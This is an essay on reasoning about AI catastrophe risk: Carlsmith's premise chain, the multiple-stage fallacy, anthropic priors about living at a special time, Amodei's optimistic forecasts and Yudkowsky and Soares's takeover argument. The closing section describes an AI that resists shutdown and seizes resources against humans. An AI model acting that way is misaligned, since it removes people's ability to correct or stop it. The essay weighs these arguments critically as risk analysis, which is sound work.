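The best-known list of steps to disaster comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will take power from humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, make plans, and understand what power would let them do.

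| Premise, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
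| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **About 5%** |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never put much weight on the exact figure. Low and high values for the premises gave him totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Anyone who now considers the first two premises settled gets 10% by multiplying his original probabilities for the other four.

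Carlsmith also warned that multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound on the risk, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

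Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, uses this example to name a pattern of reasoning that he thinks people should avoid altogether. He describes three errors that tend to come with it:

- **Too little updating.** Each probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. If Trump had won four stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in the fifth were better than they had looked in August. It is hard to revise a belief that far for a success one is only imagining.
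- **Missing routes.** There may be other ways to reach the outcome that skip some of the stages.
- **Moderate numbers.** People are reluctant to give a probability as high as 95%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. With enough stages, this reluctance can make almost anything look improbable.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the criticism to Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own estimates were 77% from a three-step version of the argument and about 69% from the full six, although both versions describe the same catastrophe.

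A more recent chain has the problem of missing routes. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives five reasons why AI might not kill or disempower everyone, such as alignment turning out to be easy or people shutting AI down after a near miss. The chance that all five fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, notes that the chain covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog separately gives an 8% chance to disasters in which people misuse AI, three times the chain's figure.

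Harms also shows that the same trick can make disaster look likely. If we split the next hundred years into single years, and a 99% chance of surviving each one sounds about right, we get a 37% chance of surviving all hundred without knowing anything about AI in any of those years.

### Ten steps at 80%

A made-up example shows how much these errors can matter. Suppose an outcome needs ten steps, each with an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is

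0.8¹⁰ = 11%.

Now suppose the steps share a cause. Perhaps AI research is either fairly easy or fairly hard, with even odds. If it is easy, each step has a 95% chance, and if it is hard, 65%. Considered alone, each step still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all ten is

(0.95¹⁰ + 0.65¹⁰) / 2 = 31%.

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer if we estimate them correctly. The first step has an 80% chance of success. Five successes would be evidence that research is probably easy, so the sixth step has a 91% chance, and by the tenth the chance is 94%. Using 80% for every step would underestimate the probability that all ten succeed by a factor of almost three.

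Next, add a second route to the same outcome, which needs only five steps at 80% each. Its chance of success is 33% if the steps are independent, and the chance that at least one route works is

1 − (1 − 0.11) × (1 − 0.33) = 40%.

| | One route | Two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 11% | 40% |
| Steps that share a cause | 31% | 52% |

So the same 80% per step can give an overall probability anywhere from 11% to 52%. But shared causes don't always raise that probability. Rapid success in AI could frighten governments into banning it. Each early step would then make a later one *less* likely, and even 11% could be too high.

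### When multiplying is right

Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes too far, because the probability that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities, and some outcomes do need many unlikely steps. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one fact, such as Trump being an unusually good campaigner, would make several premises more likely, that fact should be a premise itself.

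There is also little evidence that the method usually misleads. Yudkowsky's other main example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that people frozen after death will be revived. Kaufman objects that Yudkowsky named a fallacy on the basis of two cases. Kaufman's estimate can't yet count as a failure, because nobody knows whether revival will work. A fair test would need a large set of old forecasts of this type, including the ones that correctly gave a low probability.

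There is also a well-known error in the other direction, in which added detail can make an event seem more probable. *The Conjunction Fallacy*, from Fallacy Files, asks whether it was more likely that Kamala Harris would become the next president, or that Joe Biden would be removed from office *and* Harris would become president. The second can't be more likely, since it is one of the ways for the first to happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations, and that group gave the higher probability.

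Stories about AI are open to the same error, whether they end in a cure for ageing or in a takeover by a particular system with a particular weapon. Listing the steps helps us notice how many assumptions such a story depends on. But if the story is only one example of how things could go, its being improbable is little evidence that the general outcome is improbable.

### Is it disaster or survival that needs everything to go right?

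Soares's main complaint is that Carlsmith made disaster the outcome with many requirements, and that survival suits that role better. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy *and* researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Moderate values of 50%, 75% and 60% give

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 22.5%.

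Carlsmith's chain implies a 5% chance of this kind of catastrophe, while this one implies a 77.5% chance of disaster. They can't both be right, although each step in both chains looks modest. Soares thinks anyone who relies on one chain should have to reconcile it with the other.

Carlsmith replies that none of the three conditions is strictly necessary. People might solve alignment in ten years if it is easy, or a mediocre research community might solve it in thirty. The conditions could also share a cause, since a society competent enough to give itself more time would probably do better research. So Soares's illustration is open to the same objections as the chains he criticises.

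In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland raises a related worry about what counts as success. Carlsmith estimates the chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas Lifland would estimate the chance of reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If the world reached 2070 without a catastrophe but dangerous AI was still spreading, Carlsmith would count that as success and Lifland would not.

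A *disjunctive* argument holds that an outcome is likely because many routes lead to it, while a *conjunctive* argument needs every step to hold. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues disjunctively that AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans, since any one of several advantages, such as superior speed or mathematical ability, could be enough. But these advantages could all fail together, for instance if progress depended on slow experiments.

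Long lists of routes can therefore mislead as much as long lists of steps, a problem that *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If there are ten routes to disaster with a 10% chance each, disaster is certain if no two can happen together, 65% likely if they are independent, and only 10% likely if they all depend on the same event. Closing one route may also open another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful AI guards against some dangers but can concentrate power in a few hands.

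Format explains only part of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Soares's answer moved by eight percentage points when he changed the number of steps, but his three-step total is more than 70 points above Carlsmith's. Much of the remaining gap comes from what they expect to happen after a serious accident. Soares doubts that a trillion-dollar accident will leave humanity able to respond, because he thinks AI will pass quickly from doing less damage than that to being able to kill everyone. He also thinks people would fail to act on the warning, as he believes they did with Covid-19. Carlsmith points to the strong reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, and thinks an AI that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

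## Is it suspicious that the singularity should come in our lifetimes?

Even someone who expects a singularity eventually may find it suspicious that it should happen now. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and may exist for much longer, so it would be quite a coincidence if the biggest event in their history fell within the few decades when we are alive. Philosophers and bloggers have tried to estimate how unlikely this is. Their priors range from one in a million trillion to about 30%, and they differ this much largely because they are for different claims.

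### One lifetime in 300,000 years

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), starts from the age of our species, about 250,000 years, and allows it another 50,000. A long human life lasts about 100 years. DeBoer puts that at 0.33% of the total, but it is ten times less:

100 / 300,000 = 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000.

The correction makes his argument stronger. (If the decisive period lasted a century, a lifetime would have about twice the chance of overlapping with it, which changes little.) Astronomers assume that the Earth has no special place in the universe, and deBoer thinks we should assume by default that we have no special place in history. He accepts that some people must live at special times, but he wants extraordinary evidence from anyone who claims to be one of them, because people naturally tend to overrate the importance of their own time.

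DeBoer's calculation treats every year as equally likely to contain the decisive event. The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, tests this assumption on the past. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported a missile attack. If every year were equally likely, the chance of the closest call in 300,000 years falling within the last 41 would be about 0.014%. But nuclear weapons obviously made such a close call far more likely in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age.

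Alexander therefore asks what the events in question depend on.

| Events spread evenly over | Example | Chance for someone alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | The biggest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People | The greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technological growth | The greatest advance so far | About 15% |

The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive today, a figure deBoer also gives. The 15% is a rougher estimate, based on economic growth. World output has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year since deBoer was born. That is two-thirds of all growth ever when measured in dollars, but only 20% on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. For a measure of productivity, the shares are 35% on a linear scale and 15% on a logarithmic one. Alexander prefers the logarithmic figures, since a tractor that adds 100 bushels to a harvest of 10,000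 isn't more important than the invention of farming.

### From past advances to the next revolution

Alexander then borrows the economist Robin Hanson's definition of the singularity as an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two of those, so he doubles the 15% and gets a prior of about 30% for another within our lifetimes.

This step needs extra assumptions. The 15% is the chance that an event somewhere in the past lies in the most recent 15% of past growth. To turn it into a forecast, we have to assume that revolutions arrive at a steady rate per unit of growth, and that the period ahead will bring as much growth as deBoer has already lived through. The expected number of revolutions is then 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, and the chance of at least one is

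1 − e^(−0.3) = 26%.

Repairing the reasoning barely changes the answer, but two events are very few to estimate a rate from. A standard 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the chance anywhere from 4% to 66%. The share of growth also depends on when we start counting. A tripling of output is 20% of all logarithmic growth if the world economy started at about $500 billion a year, but only 11% if it started at $5 billion. Growth is also a poor way to measure the timing of the two revolutions, because they caused so much of it.

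The 30% also covers any change of that size, from any technology, so it is a prior for something like transformative AI, which needn't involve an intelligence explosion.

DeBoer replied in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* (2024) that growth has slowed. He compares an American who travels from 1910 to 1960 with one who travels from 1960 to 2010. The first finds indoor plumbing, electricity and refrigerators nearly everywhere, and infant mortality down from about 15% to 2.6%. The second finds better versions of the same things, and infant mortality down to 0.6%. If the coming decades bring only half as much growth as Alexander's method assumes, the 26% falls to 14%, which is still about 400 times the corrected figure of 0.033%.

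DeBoer also objects that people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much reason to think their times extraordinary. That seems true, but they would have been right. Someone in the 1810s, for example, was living through the Industrial Revolution. DeBoer's objection works better against the claim that our time is *more* important than theirs, which the philosopher William MacAskill examined.

### Are we the most influential people ever?

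The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defines a time's influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending resources directly at that time rather than investing them for later. The hinge claim is then that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

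MacAskill's main argument against it uses SSA, the rule of reasoning as if one were a random member of one's reference class. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior that we are among the million most influential is

10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 1 in a million trillion,

which is about as likely as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is 1 in 100 million.

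Improbable things happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has odds of 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe what we see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy", meaning that another explanation, not wildly improbable itself, would make it likely. The other explanation for the hinge claim is that we are reasoning badly. The Chinese statesman Li Si made a similar claim more than two thousand years ago, when he urged his ruler to unify the country because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

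MacAskill measures evidence by its Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies the odds. A medical trial that just reaches statistical significance has a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million, and he doubts that informal arguments about AI could be such strong evidence.

Another argument, which doesn't depend on priors, is that people's influence has been growing because their knowledge has. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and had never heard of most of the dangers that might end humanity, so it would have been better for him to pass any money on to us. If knowledge keeps growing, we should pass our money on to later generations too.

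MacAskill does accept some evidence that our time is unusually influential. We live on a single planet, where one person can reach nearly everyone, and we live during very fast growth. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, in 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times its present output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth this fast can't last. MacAskill thinks such facts make it plausible that the most influential people live within the next few thousand years, but not that we are those people. In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), he put the chance that this is the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%, and called those figures very unstable.

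The hinge claim is much stronger than the claim that a singularity is near. A singularity might be impossible to steer, so living just before it would give nobody much influence. It might also be one of several. If there were a 30% chance of a revolution this century, but ten revolutions of that size were still to come and each was equally likely to be the decisive one, the chance of the decisive one happening this century would be 3%. MacAskill's argument counts directly only against a singularity that fixes the whole future and that people alive now can influence. It is therefore consistent with the case he later co-wrote for a century of technological progress in a decade.

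### Mogensen's correction

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was decisive because we might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that we survive and fill the galaxy, so if we knew it was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

The change matters to the arithmetic. If the number of people to come, N, is uncertain, SSA gives a prior of

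P = Σ P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N),

the average of 1/N. This can be enormously larger than 1/E(N), one divided by the average of N. Suppose that civilisation has either two centuries left or a million, with even odds. The average is about 500,000 centuries, so someone who divides by it gets a prior of 1 in 500,000 that this century will be the most influential of those remaining. The correct prior is

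½ × ½ + ½ × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 25%.

By Mogensen's own numbers, a 10% chance that the present generation is the last raises the prior from one in a million trillion to at least one in 100,000.

Nearly all of the 25% comes from the case where the future is short. The chance that we both have a million centuries ahead and live in the one that matters most is still 1 in 2 million in the example, and MacAskill says he means this combined claim. But people who believe this century is the hinge think the two parts are linked. If the danger is concentrated in this century, a civilisation that lasts a million centuries is one that got through this century safely. Giving every century an equal chance of mattering most, given a long future, assumes that they are wrong.

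Mogensen also finds MacAskill's second argument unclear. It implies that we are the most influential people so far, which is unlikely under SSA. It also relies on a distinction between spending and investing that MacAskill never makes clear. Recruiting more altruists counts as investing, but permanently changing a society's values apparently counts as spending. For anyone trying to improve the far future, nearly everything worth doing looks like an investment.

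### A prior that favours early times

Toby Ord thinks the real mistake is weighting all centuries equally. In a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post, he argues that some events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of somebody's values, can happen only once. If such an event has a 10% chance of happening in each century, provided it hasn't happened already, the chance that it comes in the first century is 10%, in the second 9% and in the third 8.1%. Earlier centuries are more likely to contain the event because it can happen in a later one only if it hasn't happened before.

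We don't know the true chance per century, so Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession. If an event hasn't happened in *n* periods, and we start by treating every chance per period as equally plausible, the probability that it happens in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability for the next century is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers a different starting assumption, which halves this. He then measures history in lives instead of centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the coming century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. This raises the prior to 5%, or 2.5% with his preferred assumption.

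MacAskill replied that the rule gives silly answers elsewhere. The first person ever to live would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were sure to follow. If only three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to

½ + ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = ¾,

although one of them must be. The result also depends on whether we start counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the first factories.

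Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that prevent later ones, or where nobody knows how many people will come after us. He also thinks the uniform prior proves too much, since it would make extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at a single danger. Another commenter pointed out that the uniform prior has a poor record, because it would have given tiny odds to life reaching the Moon within humanity's first million years.

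Ord's reply seems right for this purpose. MacAskill's three-person example concerns a superlative, and being the strongest person ever doesn't stop anyone from being born later, but a singularity may well happen only once. Still, Ord calls the choice of prior a bit of an art, and the 5% is the probability of some pivotal event, not of one involving AI in particular.

### Karnofsky's three strange futures

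Holden Karnofsky was suspicious for years of the idea that he lived at a special time. In *The Most Important Century* (2021), a series on his blog Cold Takes, he explains that he gave up looking for a view on which our time is ordinary. He compares three:

- **His own view.** AI could set off an explosion in productivity this century, and our descendants could soon start to spread through the galaxy.
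- **A conservative view.** The same will happen, but it will take 500 years, or even 100,000.
- **A sceptical view.** It will never happen.

On a timeline of the galaxy, 100,000 years is less than one pixel wide, so the conservative view also puts us at the moment when an empty galaxy starts to fill. The sceptical view requires a reason why nobody will ever fill the galaxy, such as a limit on technology or the certain extinction of humans and their machines. Karnofsky thinks there is a more than 50% chance that some such reason holds, but he finds it strange to be nearly certain that one does.

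This is a good answer to anyone who rules out special times altogether, but it does little to explain why the singularity should come in our lifetimes. On a galactic timescale, 100 years and 100,000 look the same, but the difference determines whether anybody now alive will see the event. Karnofsky addresses this more directly in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), arguing that if a galaxy-wide civilisation will probably begin within 1,000 centuries, any one century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching it. He put the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%. To get there from 1 in 1,000, evidence has to multiply the odds by roughly 180 to 430, far less than MacAskill's 10 million.

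He also cites a report by the funder Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run at the time, that looks at the history of AI research instead of the history of humanity. People had been trying to build human-level AI only since 1956, so the next few decades would add a lot to the total effort so far. If they had been failing for a thousand years, another century of failure would be no surprise. Using little besides the record of AI research, and without assuming that we or our century are special, the report estimated an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

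### The doomsday argument

If a singularity goes well, vast numbers of people may live after it, perhaps spread over many planets. We would then be among the earliest humans. Brandon Carter, who devised the hard-steps model, also originated the doomsday argument, in which our being so early counts as evidence against such a future.

The philosopher John Leslie illustrates the doomsday argument with emeralds. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the later century, five thousand people win and three lose, so that is the sensible bet. By similar reasoning, it would be odd to find yourself among the first 100 billion humans if there will be many trillions.

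Suppose you are roughly the 100 billionth human and consider three futures. SSA gives you a 1/N chance of having exactly that place among N humans, so we divide each prior by N and rescale the results to total 100%. SIA first multiplies each prior by N, because it favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain.

| Future | Humans ever born | Prior | Under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
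| A singularity soon kills everyone | 120 billion | 20% | 77% | 20% |
| No singularity, and a modest future | 1.2 trillion | 60% | 23% | 60% |
| A good singularity, then a vast population | 120 trillion | 20% | 0.08% | 20% |

Under SIA, the multiplication and the division cancel, so the doomsday argument has no effect. MacAskill accepts SIA and agrees that it neutralises the argument, but he notes that this leaves open whether we are unusually influential.

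In the SSA column, the outlook for humanity is worse and the total probability of a singularity rises from 40% to 77%, because a singularity that kills everyone explains why there are so few humans. The doomsday argument is evidence against futures with many people, so it counts much less against a good singularity that leaves a small, long-lived population.

SIA offers a way out, but it favors crowded universes to an extreme degree. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a rule that avoids this by combining the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists with the probability of picking that person from the whole population. The second probability is the SSA step, so anyone who adopts their rule also accepts SSA.

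Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is big enough for the question. If Alice is Welsh, that is evidence about the Welsh share of the British population, whether or not we also count Americans. By the same reasoning, we can't use a class made up only of humans to infer how many thinking machines there will be.

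A parody shows what can happen when people choose the reference class freely. Gwern (2025), in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, counts 44 mentions of the doomsday argument on the website LessWrong in 16 years, treats the present mention as a random one, and concludes that people will probably stop mentioning it around 2041. The 95% interval runs from late 2025 to 2649.

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same kind of reasoning to AI. If conscious superintelligent machines will one day have most of the experience in the universe, we should be surprised to be human. So, Pereira concludes, there will probably be few such machines or none. But other animals already vastly outnumber us, which would make humans untypical even now. Pereira responds by giving larger minds more weight. If we choose that weighting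 because it makes humans typical, though, we can't use it as independent evidence that we are. The argument also fails if the machines aren't conscious.

### Simulations, and a hotel with infinitely many rooms

Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that one of three things is very probably true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate their ancestors, almost none of those that can do so choose to, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation ourselves. MacAskill's 2019 post applies this to the suspicion about timing. Historians study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, so our descendants might simulate the most important period in history many times, and most people who seem to live in it would be simulated. He is reluctant to conclude that we are simulated when the arguments for living at such a time may just be weak. Pereira adds that no computer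 can simulate a world as complex as its own at full speed, so simulations inside simulations would contain fewer and fewer minds, though a simulation that left out much of the physical detail could still contain a great many. The simulation argument is a poor reason to think a singularity is impossible, because the simulators would presumably have had something like one themselves.

The physicist David Deutsch argues that being early needs no explanation. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes a hotel with infinitely many rooms, numbered from 1. Every guest is near the beginning, because only finitely many rooms come before theirs and infinitely many come after it. If progress never ends, everyone who ever lives will be near its beginning too. There is also no way to choose a room at random with equal chances, so SSA in its simple form doesn't apply. But this only explains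 why we should be early. If growth has to slow as it meets physical limits, a few centuries will contain most of the rapid change even if progress continues forever, and Deutsch's argument doesn't explain why we live in one of them. He doesn't expect a break in history either. He thinks humans can already understand anything that can be understood, and that faster machines would help us keep up.

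### Improbable, rare or lucky?

Three different claims can hide behind the word "coincidence".

The shortness of a human lifetime is no evidence that an intelligence explosion is improbable. Suppose one is certain to happen at some unknown date within deBoer's 300,000 years. Any given lifetime would still have only a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing it. Whether it happens at all depends on things like the returns ratio and whether a war or a ban prevents it.

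**My being alive for it is improbable.** Whether this is true depends on how many people live afterwards. If 8 billion people are alive during a singularity, they are 7% of an eventual total of 120 billion humans, but only 0.007% of 120 trillion. So living through a singularity is about a thousand times rarer if humanity grows to the larger total than if the singularity kills everyone soon afterwards. Alexander makes a similar point about the end of the world. If it came tomorrow, about 7% of all humans would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes, which is roughly the chance of being born in North America.

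Being present at a very rare event doesn't show that someone is lucky, because they could die in it. Two people of the same age can also differ in luck, if one dies a year before a cure that saves the other.

### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Alexander ends with the example of a baby in a maternity ward. The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is only 0.05%, but that hardly matters if the baby can see the Hollywood sign from the window. The table shows how a Bayes factor of 100, the level that counts as decisive, changes the priors above.

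| Prior | For the claim that | After a factor of 100 | Factor needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | We are among the million most influential people (MacAskill) | 1 in a million | 100 million |
| 1 in 3,000 | The decisive event falls in a given lifetime (deBoer) | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | A given century launches a galactic civilisation (Karnofsky) | 9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 20 | A pivotal event comes within a century (Ord) | 84% | 19 |
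| 30% | A revolution like agriculture or industry comes in our lifetimes (Alexander) | 98% | 2.3 |

MacAskill gives a reason why evidence that we live at the hinge of history might not multiply the odds of that claim by more than 100. People at the birth of Christianity, in the Reformation and in the world wars could all have found strong-looking signs that they lived at the hinge. If even one of the last hundred centuries had such signs without being the hinge, then they appear about 1% of the time when the claim is false, which limits the factor to at most 100.

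This is a fair reason to discount the feeling that one's own time is momentous, but it doesn't apply to more specific evidence. Nobody in the Reformation could point to machines that did research tasks, or measure how quickly the length of those tasks was growing. In 2024 deBoer could still describe AI as a tool mainly for writing mediocre essays. The systems that METR and OpenAI measured in 2026 complete many tasks that take skilled people hours or days, and very few of the 3,000 lifetimes in his calculation would contain anything similar. That evidence easily outweighs a prior of 1 in 3,000 for the claim that AI will transform the world within the lifetimes of many people now alive.

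It is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, since AI can speed up research at first even if the returns ratio is below 1. But a low prior based on the length of human history doesn't help estimate the ratio either, because the centuries that passed before anyone built a computer don't affect how hard it is to improve AI software.

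## What would make the singularity fortunate or catastrophic?

Writers who are hopeful about the singularity and those who fear it both assume that AI will soon supply an enormous amount of cheap, fast intelligence. They disagree about what goals it would serve, who would control it and how easily people could correct a mistake. A third group expects the rest of the world to absorb AI too slowly for either outcome to happen.

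### Decades of medicine in a few years

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, gives the most detailed hopeful account. Amodei began his career as a biologist and now runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies would do everything a biologist does, from inventing methods to directing experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants.

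Biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and Amodei thinks these few discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. He gives several reasons to expect that more intelligence would produce more of them. The same people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. And most discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He guesses that the rate could rise at least tenfold, which would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

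A century of progress would not fit into one year because cells, animals and patients take time to respond. If a treatment needs five successive rounds of experiments, each lasting a year, no amount of intelligence can finish it in less than five years, though a thousand such projects could run side by side. Faster thinking therefore increases the number of treatments much more than it shortens the wait for any one of them. Amodei also lists missing data, chaotic systems, physical laws, and human rules and habits as limits. He rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world within seconds or days.

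Within these limits he still expects major advances, including the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, 95% fewer deaths from cancer, cures for most mental illness and a lifespan of about 150 years. The lifespan prediction has the weakest support. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he thinks another doubling would continue the trend. But much of the earlier gain came from saving children, as he acknowledges, while another doubling would require doctors to slow ageing itself. Drugs have extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, which is far short of doubling the human lifespan.

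Amodei is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poor countries. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000, so ten years of such growth would raise it to

$2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $12,400,

which is close to China's level today. At 5% a year it would take 37 years. Half of the 20% would have to come from better economic decisions, and governments might not want to take an AI's advice. On peace and democracy, he sees no strong reason to think that AI would help at all, because it could assist both sides of any conflict and would make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. His mechanism is a reason to expect better medicine, but it doesn't give us much reason to expect a better society.

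### A proof takes a day to check, a drug takes years

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it should be one of the first fields to speed up, and it did speed up in 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had produced the proof over several months with Anthropic's model Claude.

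The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written programs had accepted the reasoning. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

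People will need much longer to understand the proof than AI needed to produce it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres records, expects distilling the ideas to take years. Settling a famous question this quickly is a benefit, but mathematicians also want to know *why* the hypothesis is true.

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick a biological target for a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, and testing the drug in people has already taken longer. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but each group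 had fewer than 20 patients, and the drug still has to succeed in a much larger trial.

So the evidence from medicine fits Amodei's account of what limits progress, but it doesn't yet confirm the tenfold acceleration. To confirm that, we would need many more drugs that are shown to work in patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he also argues that companies must slow down.

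### The argument that everyone would die

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developers grow an AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well by some measure, but nobody chooses its goals or can read them off the numbers.
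2. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. The one the AI ends up with will probably not be the one its developers intended, and the difference will show once the AI has options that it lacked in training.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power, and harder to achieve after being switched off. A sufficiently capable AI would therefore take resources that humans need and stop humans from interfering.
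4. It would win, because it would be much better than us at strategy and technology.
5. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

They support the second step with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to have surviving children, and one result was a taste for sugar, which signalled nourishing food. We later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. We understand what natural selection favoured, but that doesn't make us want it. Similarly, the AI in their story would know what its developers had wanted but not care. People would die because it had other uses for their surroundings or because they might build a rival, even if it hated no one.

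On the fourth step, critics often ask how a computer program could kill eight billion people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that you can be sure of losing to the best chess program without being able to predict its moves. That is fair if the contest resembles chess, but chess has fixed rules and no hidden information. An AI trying to defeat humanity would need to learn about the physical world, and Amodei's point about slow experiments would apply to its weapons as much as to our medicines, though this might only delay the AI and not save us.

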